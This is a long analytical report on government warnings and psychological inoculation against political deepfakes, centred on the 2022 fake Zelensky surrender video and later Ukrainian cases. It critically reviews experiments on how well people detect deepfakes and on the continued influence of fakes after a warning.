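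It is also unknown whether the warning made people doubt real atrocities. Civilians had been dying in eastern Ukraine since 2014, and authentic footage of a deadly Ukrainian strike would have shown much of what Kirby described, including explosions, bodies and grieving Russian speakers. Anyone who believed his warning would have had a reason to dismiss such footage as fake. Russia was already casting doubt on real events. When shelling hit a kindergarten in eastern Ukraine that February, Russian-linked outlets blamed Western secret services and then the Ukrainian army, while a Russian diplomat suggested the attack had never happened.

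## Ukraine's warning of a fake surrender video, 2022

The staged atrocity video that Washington predicted in February 2022 apparently never appeared. A month later Ukraine's government predicted a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky surrendering, and two weeks after the warning hackers released one. Few people seem to have believed it. But the fake was crude, Zelensky denied it almost at once, and Meta took it down the same day, so it is hard to tell how much the warning contributed to their disbelief.

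### The warning of 2 March

Six days after the full-scale invasion began, the Ukrainian government's Center for Strategic Communications warned that Russia might be preparing a deepfake of Zelensky announcing surrender, according to Wired's *A Zelensky Deepfake Was Quickly Defeated. The Next One Might Not Be* (2022). The centre asked readers to imagine seeing this on television. "You see it, you hear it – so it's true," the English text continues. "But this is not true." The centre explained that algorithms could produce videos almost indistinguishable from real ones, and that this one would be meant to spread panic and persuade troops to surrender. It added that Ukraine would not capitulate.

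It is not certain which agency wrote this. IFLScience quotes it from the centre's Facebook page. But the next morning, the Institute of Mass Information, a Ukrainian media organisation, attributed nearly the same words to the Center for Countering Disinformation, a separate state body, in *Russia will use deep-fake about Ukraine's capitulation* (2022). Both agencies may have issued the warning.

Ukraine's military intelligence agency also issued a warning. On 3 March, Balachuk (2022) reported in the Ukrainska Pravda article *Intelligence* that the agency had information about a planned video with Zelensky's face. The agency asked people not to believe "this and similar statements" because Ukraine would never surrender. That month it also released a video about how states could use deepfakes to sow panic, according to Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'*.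 Some people may have heard the prediction even earlier, since Twomey and colleagues date Ukrainian warnings of such a deepfake to the months before the invasion.

The centre's text contains both parts of a psychological inoculation, a threat and a refutation. The centre warned that an enemy was about to exploit people's tendency to believe what they see and hear in a video, and it said in advance that the recording would be a forgery and that Ukraine would not capitulate. The imagined broadcast works as the weakened dose, because readers first encounter the surrender in a form that can hardly persuade anyone. The centre also explained Russia's motive, so readers who later saw the video would know why someone had made it.

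The second half of the refutation is more useful because, like Sweden's standing rule, it holds no matter how good the forgery is. Military intelligence relied on the same reason and came even closer to the Swedish rule by including "similar statements".

The centre's claim about the quality of deepfakes was riskier because it amounted to a general warning, which applied to genuine videos of Zelensky as much as to a fake one. His government relied on genuine videos to show Ukrainians that he was still in Kyiv and in charge.

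### The hack and the response

Press reports from the time date the fake to Wednesday 16 March. The *Russian War Report* (2022) by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, is also dated 16 March. Twomey and colleagues give 14 March, but the tweets they collected about deepfakes peaked from 16 to 18 March, so the earlier date is probably a mistake.

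The hackers used established news outlets. Thalen reports in *Hackers drop deepfake of Zelenskyy ordering troops to surrender* that they put the video on the website of Segodnya, a Ukrainian tabloid, and a false text message on the live news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24. The channel said its website had also been attacked. Wired reports that the hackers put a still from the video there, while Michigan Public reports that the video itself appeared briefly.

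*Deepfake President Zelensky calls on Ukraine to surrender, as TV station hacked* (Cluley, 2022) describes the video, in which a figure resembling Zelensky stood behind a podium and said he had "decided to return Donbas". He said the army's efforts had failed and advised listeners to lay down their arms and go back to their families. The clip ran for about a minute. Roman Osadchuk, a researcher at the Atlantic Council, told Michigan Public that the hackers also claimed in their messages that Zelensky had fled Kyiv.

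Advice to check the source could have misled people here, because the source was a real Ukrainian news organisation. The government's warning still applied.

Ukraine 24 announced that hackers had attacked it, and minutes later Zelensky posted a video in which he called the fake a childish provocation. He said that if he were to ask anyone to lay down their arms, it would be the Russian soldiers. Ukraine's defence ministry shared his reply on Twitter.

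Zelensky's denial was also a video, so anyone who saw both clips saw him appear to contradict himself. The advance warning could plausibly have helped most here, because it told people which video to believe before either had appeared. But people who had watched him lead the war for three weeks may have known which to believe without the warning.

Meta's head of security policy, Nathaniel Gleicher, announced the same day that the company had found and removed the video. International Business Times' *Deepfake Video Shows Zelensky Asking Ukrainians To Surrender To Russia* quotes him as saying that it had appeared "on a reportedly compromised website" and then spread across the internet. YouTube also removed copies. Twitter deleted copies posted to deceive people but allowed those posted to expose the fake. Meanwhile, the surrender message gained a wider audience on VKontakte, a Russian social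 network that Kremlin allies control.

Nobody has established who made the video. Segodnya and Ukraine 24 blamed "enemy hackers", and many news reports blamed the Russian government, which has not claimed responsibility. Twomey and colleagues found no significant evidence that it was involved.

### Why the fake failed

Sam Gregory, who works on deepfakes at the human rights group Witness, told Michigan Public that the advance warning and Zelensky's quick denial had helped slow the video's spread in the West. Wired also credited the government's preparation, along with the fast reactions of Zelensky, the television channel and the platforms. Hatmaker (2022), in *Meta takes down deepfake of Ukraine’s President Zelensky surrendering*, wrote that both the government and the social media companies appeared to have been ready.

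John Scott-Railton, a researcher at Citizen Lab, did not mention the warning when he explained why the fake video of Zelensky failed. "The deepfake wasn't convincing, and he could reply fast," he told Fortune (2022). Viewers noticed that the head did not fit the body, the figure hardly moved, and the voice and accent were wrong. Shayan Sardarizadeh, a journalist who tracks online falsehoods, ranked it among the worst deepfakes he had seen. A fake this poor might have failed even without a warning.

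Ukrainians also had good reason to doubt the announcement. Zelensky had been leading the country's resistance for three weeks, and Kyiv had not fallen. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology at the research organisation CNA, told Wired that a more professional video could have caused a lot of confusion if released early in a more successful Russian advance on the capital. People would then have found a surrender easier to believe, and Ukraine would have had more trouble broadcasting a denial.

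As with the US disclosure, no one has compared people who had heard the warning with similar people who had not. A valid comparison would have required both groups to judge the fake before hearing Zelensky's denial. A survey afterwards would have been a poor substitute, because people who follow government announcements closely are also likely to trust the government and hear its denials early.

The warning may also have helped defeat the fake by preparing the president's staff to film a reply or Meta's staff to look out for the clip, even if it didn't change how citizens judged videos. This remains a guess, because Meta and YouTube declined to say how they had found the clip, and Twitter credited outside reporting. The possibility matters for policy because a government could alert broadcasters and platforms privately, without telling the whole population to distrust video.

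Two other impersonations from the same months offer rough comparisons. One is a deepfake in which Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, announced peace. Its makers had altered the mouth movements in a real address of 21 February, according to Snopes' *Putin Deepfake Imagines Russian President Announcing Surrender*. The person who posted an early copy on Reddit acknowledged that it was fake. Serhii Sternenko, who shared it on Twitter, did the same in a follow-up tweet that praised it as better work than the Zelensky video. Because of these admissions, the case is weak evidence that such fakes fail even without a government warning.

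The other comparison gives less support to public awareness as a defence. In June 2022 the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna each held a video call with a man they took for Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv, until his questions became strange. The Zelensky fake had been international news for three months, but hearing about one expected deepfake had not prepared these experienced politicians for a different impersonation. Similarly, McGuire's students gained little immediate protection against arguments that their refutation had not covered.

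The call was probably not a deepfake in the usual sense. Two Russian comedians known as Vovan and Lexus claimed responsibility, and Twomey and colleagues think they most likely reused clips from an earlier interview or altered the lip movements. The caller insisted on speaking Russian, although Klitschko is fluent in German. Someone told only to look for signs of AI might have missed that clue. Asking about something the two mayors had discussed before would have tested the caller regardless of the technology he used.

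### What Twitter users wrote

Twomey and colleagues provide the closest thing to evidence about the audience. They collected 4,869 tweets, excluding retweets, from January to the start of August 2022 that contained the word "deepfake" along with "Zelensky", "Ukraine" or "Putin". They then discarded 1,984 that only passed on news articles, 212 that consisted of links to images or videos, 590 duplicates, 691 in languages they were not studying and 161 with too little text to interpret, which left 1,231.

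The researchers read these tweets and grouped them by theme, with one of them doing most of the work. They report how often each theme came up but caution that they did not carry out a formal content analysis. Some of their counts are:

| Theme | References |
|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories about deepfaked world leaders | 155 |
| Comments on the technical quality of deepfakes, often on how poor it was | 109 |
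| Lost trust in footage from the war | 85 |
| Real media called fake | 60 |
| Encouragement of healthy scepticism | 39 |
| News of the fake treated as expected | 36 |
| The whole war called a deepfake | 21 |
| Deepfakes correctly identified | 11 |

The 36 references to an expected fake are the most direct sign that the warning reached anyone in this sample. The researchers attribute them to the Ukrainian government's prebunking, which is plausible, but some users may have learned of the warning only afterwards, from articles about the fake. Even users who remembered the warning might have recognised such a clumsy video without it.

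Many users complained that the fake was less convincing than the warnings had suggested. The centre had told people to expect a video almost indistinguishable from reality, but it showed a motionless figure with a head that did not match its body. The exaggeration probably did no harm in this case, because the refutation did not depend on the quality of the video. It could still have led people to take the next warning less seriously, or to assume that Russia could not make a better fake.

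The researchers also report a burst of 441 tweets on one day, largely from spam and from news coverage of American and Ukrainian warnings. They date it to 2 February, the day before the US disclosure, but describe it as the peak of a wave that grew in the week before the invasion and the first weeks of the war. The date may be a mistake for 2 March, when the Center for Strategic Communications issued its warning. If so, the warning drew attention abroad immediately, though much of it was headlines and spam.

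### Real footage that people called fake

The figures of 60 and 11 mean that users called real media fake more than five times as often as they correctly identified a deepfake. They do not mean that people were five times as likely to be wrong as right. In signal detection theory, the 11 are hits and the 60 are false alarms. To calculate the hit rate, the researchers would also need to know how many fakes people missed, and to calculate the false alarm rate, how many real videos they accepted.

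The search could not capture most of those cases, because a person fooled by a deepfake has no reason to write the word "deepfake", and people seldom tweet that an ordinary news clip looks authentic. Sixty false accusations would be a false-alarm rate of 60% if users had watched 100 real videos, but only 0.06% if they had watched 100,000. The study therefore shows that false accusations happened but does not estimate how common they were.

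Many of the accusations were about one video of Putin, in which his hand seemed to pass through a microphone. Analysis later showed this was a flaw in the recording, but many users took it as proof of a deepfake. Some used it to argue that he was in hiding or seriously ill, as others later did with real videos of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. A few tabloids picked up the rumour that a deepfake had temporarily replaced Putin, and Twitter users then cited their articles as evidence.

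The Putin case also shows a weakness in teaching people to look for visual flaws. Such a lesson might list a hand appearing to pass through a solid object as a sign of a deepfake, but in this case that sign led viewers to think a real video was fake.

The word "deepfake" also caused confusion. In January and early February, 22 references were to fears that Russia would use a deepfake as a pretext for war, although US officials that February described a film with actors and corpses. Other users called computer graphics deepfakes, or applied the word to politicians they disliked. Twomey and colleagues fault governments and news media for adding to the confusion by calling doubtful cases, such as the Klitschko call, deepfakes. People who think AI is behind every deception may come to suspect it in every odd-looking video.

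The Ukrainian government also made synthetic media. In March 2022 it released a computer-generated video of Paris under bombardment. In April it worked with Reface, a Ukrainian AI company, on a deepfake of Putin walking through the ruined city of Mariupol and describing Russian war crimes. Neither was meant to deceive, and many users liked the educational deepfakes. But the researchers counted 15 references in which the government's productions led people to distrust its other material. One user wondered whether Ukraine had also fabricated evidence of Russian involvement in the 2014 downing of Flight MH17, an airliner, over eastern Ukraine.

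Fifteen references are few, and people who already distrusted Ukraine may have written them. Still, the researchers' advice that governments avoid deepfakes in their own messages is sensible. A government can explain the technology without showing that it knows how to use it, and a satirical video matters little compared with being believed about a massacre.

Their conclusion about warnings is harder to support. They write that efforts to raise awareness of deepfakes may undermine trust in real videos, and that governments should weigh prebunking against this risk. The tweets they studied are consistent with that, but users could also have become suspicious because of the Zelensky fake itself, older conspiracy beliefs, or propagandists pretending to be ordinary people. They did not compare users who had seen a warning with users who had not, so they cannot separate the effect of warnings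 from these other causes.

It also leaves out the people the warning was meant to protect. The tweets were in English, German and French. The researchers excluded Ukrainian and Russian partly because they were not fluent in either language, and partly for ethical reasons, since the search might have turned up distressing combat footage. Twitter was also relatively unpopular in Eastern Europe. A soldier near Kyiv who saw the fake had far more at stake than a user in Dublin or Berlin, and knew far more about whether his army was surrendering.

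### Fakes of lesser-known politicians in 2026

The March 2022 fake was about as easy to warn people against as a deepfake could be. The Decoder cautioned at the time that its failure didn't prove social media was resilient, since a much better version would take only a few hours to make. By November 2023, pro-Kremlin sources had released three fake videos of General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, in which he appeared to blame Zelensky for the death of his aide. According to DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024), the gestures and expressions were still awkward, but the videos were more advanced than the Zelensky fake.

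Later deepfakes targeted less prominent people. In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers who appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. The website gen-ai.news (2026), in *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers*, reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, counted about 130,000 views in two weeks. A video of an invented Ukrainian soldier questioning his sacrifice drew far more, over 915,000 views, after a Facebook page posted it in May 2026, according to Euromaidan Press. Neither figure shows how many different people watched the videos or believed them.

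A fake video of a lawmaker does less damage than a convincing fake of the president, because a lawmaker cannot order an army to stop fighting. It is also harder to warn against. In 2022 the government could name the one man whose surrender would matter, but Ukraine's parliament has 450 seats, and forgers can also use former officials. Detector Media describes a deepfake of one former official, Rostyslav Shurma, that promoted capitulating on Putin's terms. Its makers had mixed Russian phrases into his Ukrainian, a mistake that better tools could remove.

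Viewers also have less to compare the fake with, because millions of Ukrainians knew how Zelensky spoke and moved, but few would notice a wrong accent in a lawmaker they had never heard. A lawmaker's denial will also reach fewer people. Gregory had made a similar point in 2022 about a video from Myanmar, in which a detained former minister appeared to confess to giving cash and gold to the country's ousted leader, Aung San Suu Kyi. His distorted face and voice made many people suspect a fake, but he was not free to settle the question as Zelensky could.

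The biggest difference is that real lawmakers sometimes do call for negotiations. The refutation that worked for the president, that he would never say this, is much weaker for a member of parliament. Suppose that real and fake videos of a certain kind look identical, and that viewers expect r real ones and f fakes in a month. The probability that any one of them is real is then

r / (r + f)

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that in March 2022 viewers expect 0.01 real videos of a presidential surrender. If a warning raises the number of fakes they expect from 0.05 to 0.5, the probability that a surrender video is real falls from 17% to 2%. Suppose they also expect two real videos of lawmakers calling for peace talks. If a warning raises the expected number of fakes from 0.5 to 5, the probability that such a video is real falls from 80% to 29%. The warning multiplies the expected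 fakes by ten in both cases, but people who then reject every video of either kind will be wrong about 2% of the surrender videos and 29% of the lawmakers' videos.

A government that issued such a warning would also have a political interest in it. If officials told Ukrainians to disbelieve lawmakers who called for talks, they would discredit real opponents as well as deepfakes. A lawmaker who regretted a genuine statement could also dismiss the recording as a deepfake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

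Ukraine's armed forces later issued a broader warning about deepfakes of officials and commanders, declaring that the country's entire military and political leadership was united, according to RBC-Ukraine. That gave people a reason to reject any video of leaders turning on one another, but only until the leaders disagreed in public. In the summer of 2026 Zelensky dismissed his popular defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, who later called for wartime elections. *Russian disinformation tests its Ukraine election playbook* (Fornusek, 2026) describes the street protests that followed the dismissal and the fakes that exploited them, including a fabricated news video about a plot to assassinate Fedorov.

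Fast removal is also less dependable. The lawmakers' videos circulated on Telegram, which moderates content less than the large Western networks. A study described in Korabelov.info's *"Draft-dodgers" and "people-hunters"* identified at least 159 channels and pages for blocking on several platforms, including Telegram. By the time the researchers wrote up the study, platforms had removed or blocked 29 pages and three posts.

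Specific warnings cannot keep up with the volume of false claims. Maitland and Lee (2025) report that NewsGuard had debunked 400 false Russian claims about the war by December 2025. Many fakes also don't depict a real person who could issue a denial. UNN's *A wave of fake AI videos about Ukrainian soldiers 'surrendering' is spreading* reports that the Center for Countering Disinformation debunked AI-made TikTok videos of unnamed soldiers surrendering in large numbers near Pokrovsk. In November 2026 The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* cited a Financial Times report that Russian units were using AI videos to claim towns they had not captured. A standing rule would not work here either, because soldiers do surrender and towns do fall.

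Ukrainians now hear different advice from what they heard in 2022. Korabelov.info passes on a recommendation not to trust a video merely because it looks realistic, and to check where the statement was published. If a clip of a lawmaker appears on someone else's channel, for example, viewers could check her own account before believing it. This takes more effort than remembering that the president will not surrender, and it fails if hackers control the account, but it lets people confirm a real statement as well as reject a fake one.

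## Experiments that inoculate people against deepfakes

In Ukraine, nobody could compare people who had heard the warning with similar people who had missed it. Psychologists can make that comparison by randomly choosing who gets a warning before showing everyone the same videos. Most such experiments find that a warning or a short lesson makes people more likely to call a deepfake fake. Fewer check how it affects trust in real videos. Several also find that people still believe part of what a deepfake showed them after accepting that it is fake.

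### Inoculation by video, text and game

The preprint *Psychological inoculation against deepfakes* comes closest to McGuire's original method. The researchers preregistered the study and assigned 297 people to either an inoculation video or a control treatment. The inoculation video warned viewers that deepfakes might manipulate them, then presented a weakened example and refuted it. All participants then classified ten videos as real or deepfaked.

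Inoculated participants were more accurate, with a Cohen's d of 0.625. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations of individual scores, and is unrelated to the sensitivity measure d′. The abstract also gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 1.32, which cannot belong to that estimate because an interval for d should be roughly symmetric around the estimate. With 297 people, the interval would run from about 0.39 to 0.86.

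The printed interval does make sense as the gain in the number of videos classified correctly. Its midpoint is 0.965 and its margin is 0.355, which implies a standard error of 0.18. If the two groups were equal in size, dividing the midpoint by the standard error and multiplying by √(4/297) gives a d of 0.62, almost exactly the published figure. So inoculated people probably classified about one more video in ten correctly.

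The abstract gives one accuracy figure for real and fake videos combined, so we can't tell whether that result is good news without knowing how many of the ten videos were fake. Warning B, the invented example that only made people more suspicious, left the number of correct answers unchanged because the test had as many real videos as fakes. On a test with eight fakes and two real videos, the same increase in suspicion alone would raise the average score from 5.6 to 6.8, a bigger gain than the one in the experiment.

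The inoculation also made people more motivated to resist deepfakes and more confident that they could recognise them. The researchers report that this confidence statistically accounted for part of the improvement. This doesn't establish that confidence caused the improvement, because the researchers randomised only who saw the video. People who learned more from it may have felt more confident as a result.

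Zhang, Kim and Scott (2025), in *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation*, compared two forms of inoculation, a text warning and an interactive game, with no inoculation. Participants then watched a deepfake of Joe Biden or Donald Trump that either matched or contradicted their own opinion on an issue. Inoculated participants were more aware of deepfakes and found the video less credible. They also reported stronger intentions to debunk deepfakes and look for further information, though people may not act on the intentions they report in a survey.

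In their experiment, participants who saw a deepfake that contradicted their opinion agreed more with its false message. This is surprising because people usually accept what suits them and argue with the rest. The result gives some reason to doubt that people's commitment to fighting on would be enough to protect them against a fake surrender video. But it comes from a single experiment on American politics, which tested opinions about an issue rather than beliefs about what a president has just announced.

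A lecture can also raise detection scores. *The effect of media literacy on misinformation and deep fake video detection* reports an experiment with 204 highly educated Egyptians, divided into three groups. One group heard a lecture on misinformation in general, another heard one on deepfakes, and the third heard neither. Both lectures seemed to help people detect fakes. However, both test items, a Facebook post and a deepfake video, were false, so a listener who had learned only to distrust everything would have scored full marks.

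### Lessons in visual flaws

The most informative experiment on what a lesson does to trust in real material used still images. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, recruited 1,200 Americans and analysed answers from 1,112. They compared five short lessons with no lesson at all:

- Written tips described common errors in AI images, such as merged fingers, glossy skin, impossible shadows and scenes unlikely to occur in real life.
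- A visual version paired each tip with an example image.
- A game gave players 30 seconds to click on the error in each example.
- A feedback exercise had people judge ten images and told them after each one whether they were right, without any tips.
- A short text explained how AI generates images.

Each participant then judged ten fake and five real images. The last column below shows d′, which is approximate because it was calculated from the group averages.

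| Lesson | Fakes flagged | Real images flagged | Sensitivity d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 16.0% | 1.28 |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 17.0% | 1.44 |
| Tips with examples | 74.3% | 20.0% | 1.49 |
| Game | 65.7% | 18.6% | 1.30 |
| Feedback | 60.0% | 15.7% | 1.26 |
| How AI makes images | 64.5% | 16.0% | 1.37 |

Only the two sets of tips significantly raised the detection of fakes. People who saw the illustrated tips caught the most fakes, 13 percentage points more than people given no lesson, but they also rejected more real images. Judging by the d′ figures, most of the illustrated tips' advantage over the written ones came from extra suspicion of images in general. The game did not significantly raise detection, even though researchers who design inoculations often favour games because they hold people's attention.

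The tests by Geissler and colleagues do not establish their conclusion that the lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images. To show that a lesson was harmless, they set out to rule out any change larger than five points in accuracy on real images, but they could not do so for any of the five lessons. For the illustrated tips, the plausible range ran from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 9.2.

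If 10 of 1,000 images were fake, as in the earlier example, people who saw the illustrated tips would catch about one more fake than people with no lesson, but would also reject about 39 more real images. People who saw the written tips would catch just under one more fake and reject about 10 more real images. The differences on real images might be due to chance, but they give a government reason to prefer the written tips.

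Two weeks later, 764 participants came back and judged a new set of images. The group that had seen illustrated tips flagged 68.4% of fakes, compared with 63.5% for the group that had no lesson. The gap had shrunk from 13 points to five and was no longer statistically significant, though a test with a sample of this size could easily have missed a small lasting benefit.

Video gives less consistent results. In Huang and Hu (2025), *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*, US residents received a warning, tips on spotting deepfakes or both, as text, an infographic or a video. The tips improved detection. Accuracy was still high a week later in all the groups, so this result does not show that the tips were why it lasted. People in some groups had become less sure of their own abilities, though.

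Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025), in *The Short-Term Impact of an On-Site Literacy Intervention on Discerning Deepfake Videos*, tested 1,361 people in Switzerland on ten-second clips, using high-quality deepfakes. A brief lesson on visual features had no direct effect. Whether it helped depended on people's earlier experience with deepfakes and their existing media literacy, which is discouraging for a message meant for a whole population. An earlier British experiment, which Hedrih (2024) describes in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, asked people to pick out the one deepfake among five videos. Only 21.6% chose correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

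### Discrediting AI in advance

If people cannot tell deepfakes from real recordings, a government could instead try to discredit the source by teaching people that AI-generated material is unreliable. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, using written articles rather than deepfakes. They used ChatGPT to write a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone, and measured how far American readers adopted its conclusions.

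In the first experiment, with 603 participants, some readers began with a passage explaining that AI systems absorb human biases and make things up. After the article, others saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it can make mistakes. The passage lowered people's trust in AI-generated information but did not measurably reduce the article's influence on them. The disclaimer did not measurably reduce either one. Readers were also no less influenced when the byline named ChatGPT than when it named a human author.

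The second experiment had 620 participants and a new article full of invented experts and statistics. This time the researchers also tested a correction, shown after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and it summarised the criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced the article's influence (d = 0.36). The advance passage had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant (d = 0.25). But the difference between the two effects was not significant either, so the experiment does not show that debunking works better than prebunking.

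Readers who got both the advance passage and the correction ended up close to a control group that had not read the misleading arguments. The researchers overstate this result when they write that the combination eliminated the article's influence, because their statistical evidence that none remained was weak. The correction also had a timing advantage, since it came right before a one-minute puzzle and the questions, whereas people who got only the advance passage read a whole persuasive article after it.

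Deepfakes of officials pose a more basic problem. These readers knew that ChatGPT had written the article because the researchers told them so three times, but someone who forges a video of a president does not disclose that it is fake. Until viewers suspect that AI made the video, they are deciding whether to trust the president, so distrust of AI cannot protect them.

### Why knowing it is fake may not be enough

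In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether viewers who are warned about a deepfake, and recognise it as fake, disregard what they saw. In two experiments, Americans watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In a third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confess to eating a burger. The researchers filmed actors performing each script and also made a deepfake of it, using face-swapping software for Carter and an AI video generator for Palmer. After exclusions, the three experiments had 175, 275 and 223 participants.

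Before watching the video, some participants read a specific warning that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". In the second experiment, others read a general warning that deepfakes exist. A control group watched Carter with slot-machine noise covering the incriminating words. Participants rated the person's guilt and explained their answers. The table gives the share in the second and third experiments who judged the person guilty because of the video's content.

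| Video | Warning | Carter | Palmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | None | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake | General | 62.5% | not tested |
| Deepfake | Specific | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real | None | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real | General | 82.1% | not tested |
| Real | Specific, and untrue | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Words obscured | None | 10.4% | not tested |

About half of the people who read a specific warning still relied on the fake confession. On a guilt scale from −3 to 3, the score was 2.14 among people who saw the Carter deepfake without a warning and −0.29 among those who saw the video with obscured words. The specific warning lowered the deepfake's score to 0.62, removing a little over 60% of its effect.

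Some of these people may not have believed the warning, so the researchers also looked at those who accepted that the video was fake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the flagged deepfake accepted this, and 28 of those 52 still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it. In the third experiment, 15 of the 30 who accepted that the video was fake still judged him guilty for that reason.

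The general warning did not make people more likely to think the video was a deepfake, but it lowered their ratings of Carter's guilt, whether the confession was fake or real. They seem to have trusted the recording less without concluding that anyone had forged it. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings altogether, and they cite an earlier study by Ternovski and colleagues in which warnings led people to distrust real videos.

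A serious objection to these experiments is that participants may have judged John Carter as they would a film character, who is guilty if the plot makes him so. Carter does not exist, and apart from a brief introduction, participants knew only what the video showed about him. The researchers found no sign of this confusion in the written explanations, but they concede that they cannot rule it out. The groups were also small, with 34 to 48 people in each condition of the second experiment.

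Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) dealt with the problem of sample size in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* by recruiting 1,250 people in Britain for each of two experiments. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. The warning was more cautious, describing the content as "likely to be false". It reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but viewers who had read it still believed he was guilty more strongly than people who had never seen the video.

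In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. With both a warning and the unflattering introduction, the video still had about half the effect it had with the flattering introduction and no warning. The setting was again fictional, and the team included both Clark and Lewandowsky, so the study is better seen as a larger test of the same idea than as an independent one.

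The researchers suggest that a warning leaves a gap in people's understanding of what happened. Someone caused the crash, and once viewers disregard the witness they have no other suspect, so they go back to the one they were given. The bribery warning had a similar weakness, because it said the video was fake but not that Carter was honest. Ukraine's March 2022 warning did better on this point because it also told people what was true.

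### Real politicians and fact-checks

*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues, reports on deepfakes of real politicians. According to Petrova's summary, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026), the researchers surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times in a week in 2021. Participants saw either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi sympathised with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, delivered a tirade against immigrants.

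Viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than the real speeches but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. Opinions fell most among the politicians' own supporters, perhaps because opponents' ratings had little room to fall. A fact-check shown right after the video made people even less likely to believe it but did not improve their opinion of the politician. Tips on spotting fabricated news, given before the video, had almost no measurable effect.

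The damage had mostly faded by the end of the week. That is reassuring in an election campaign with months to run, but less so in a war, where a few days of doubt about a commander could matter. In the American sample, a second viewing increased the damage without making the video more believable. Broadcasters who replay a fake to expose it might therefore harm the person they are defending.

Fact-checks did better in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025), an experiment with 2,085 participants. Fake videos falsely implicating a politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal hurt the politician's standing, but a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the harm and sometimes removed it. The two studies used different politicians, accusations and corrections, so it is hard to tell why their results conflicted. The harm from a fake scandal may be easier to repair because the scandal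 rests on a factual claim that a journalist can refute, whereas a list of corrections may not change the impression that an offensive speech leaves of the speaker.

The same distinction affects how much of this applies to a fake surrender. A viewer who knows that the Carter video is fake can still suspect Carter of taking bribes, because a confession can be true even if the recording is forged. But an order has force only if the person in charge gave it. A soldier who is certain that the president did not tell him to lay down his arms has no order to obey, however vividly he remembers the video, though he might still wonder whether the president is losing heart.

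Lasting influence is therefore likely to be a bigger problem with fake accusations than with fake orders. The Zaluzhnyi deepfakes of 2023, in which the general seemed to blame Zelensky for his aide's death, could have fed a suspicion that some viewers already held. Proving the videos fake would not prove Zelensky blameless. No experiment appears to have compared the two kinds of fake, so this conclusion is inferred from how each kind of message works.

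### How visual clues go out of date

Teaching people to spot visual flaws also becomes less useful as forgers' tools improve. The videos of Pelosi and Buma had minor glitches and used voice actors. Geissler and colleagues took many of their fake images from the image generators DALL-E 3 and Midjourney and taught people to look for errors common in such images. Experiments published in 2025 could not test whether their lessons work on video from 2026 generators.

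An outdated lesson can do more harm than no lesson. Suppose people learn to look for a flaw that appears in 60% of fakes and 5% of real videos. A viewer who initially thinks a video is 50% likely to be fake should raise that estimate to 92% if the flaw is present and lower it to 30% if it is absent. If generators improve until only 5% of fakes have the flaw, it will be equally common in fakes and real videos, so the estimate should stay at 50% either way. Someone who still follows the old lesson will be too suspicious of real footage with a glitch, such as the video in which Putin's hand seemed to pass through a microphone, and too trusting of forgeries without one.

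Clark and Lewandowsky's results suggest that people rely on visual flaws whether or not anyone has taught them to. In the first experiment, among participants who had read the specific warning and thought the deepfake was fake, 62% justified their answer by something in the video, such as a visual defect, and 42% mentioned the warning. In the third experiment, the figures were 80% and 20%. Yet without a warning, people in the second experiment rated the face-swapped video (0.27 on a scale from −3 to 3) no more likely to be fake than the real one (0.33).

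The specific warning raised suspicion more for the fake video (1.88) than for the genuine one (0.97), so some of the defects were probably real and became noticeable once people had a reason to look. But the false warning also raised suspicion of the genuine video, which had no AI defects to find. Viewers who follow a warning but think they are judging by their own eyes may overestimate how well they would judge videos without one.

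Flaws in synthetic speech may remain noticeable to some audiences for longer than to others. Spearing and colleagues made two versions of their hit-and-run deepfake, one with a British accent and one with an Indian accent. They expected British participants to trust the Indian-accented witness less, but participants trusted her more and were less likely to think the video was fake. This may be because people notice artificial speech more easily in an accent they know well. But the test used only one synthetic voice for each accent, so the Indian-accented voice may simply have been better made. If the first explanation is right, a fake that Ukrainians dismiss because of its accent could still convince viewers in allied countries.

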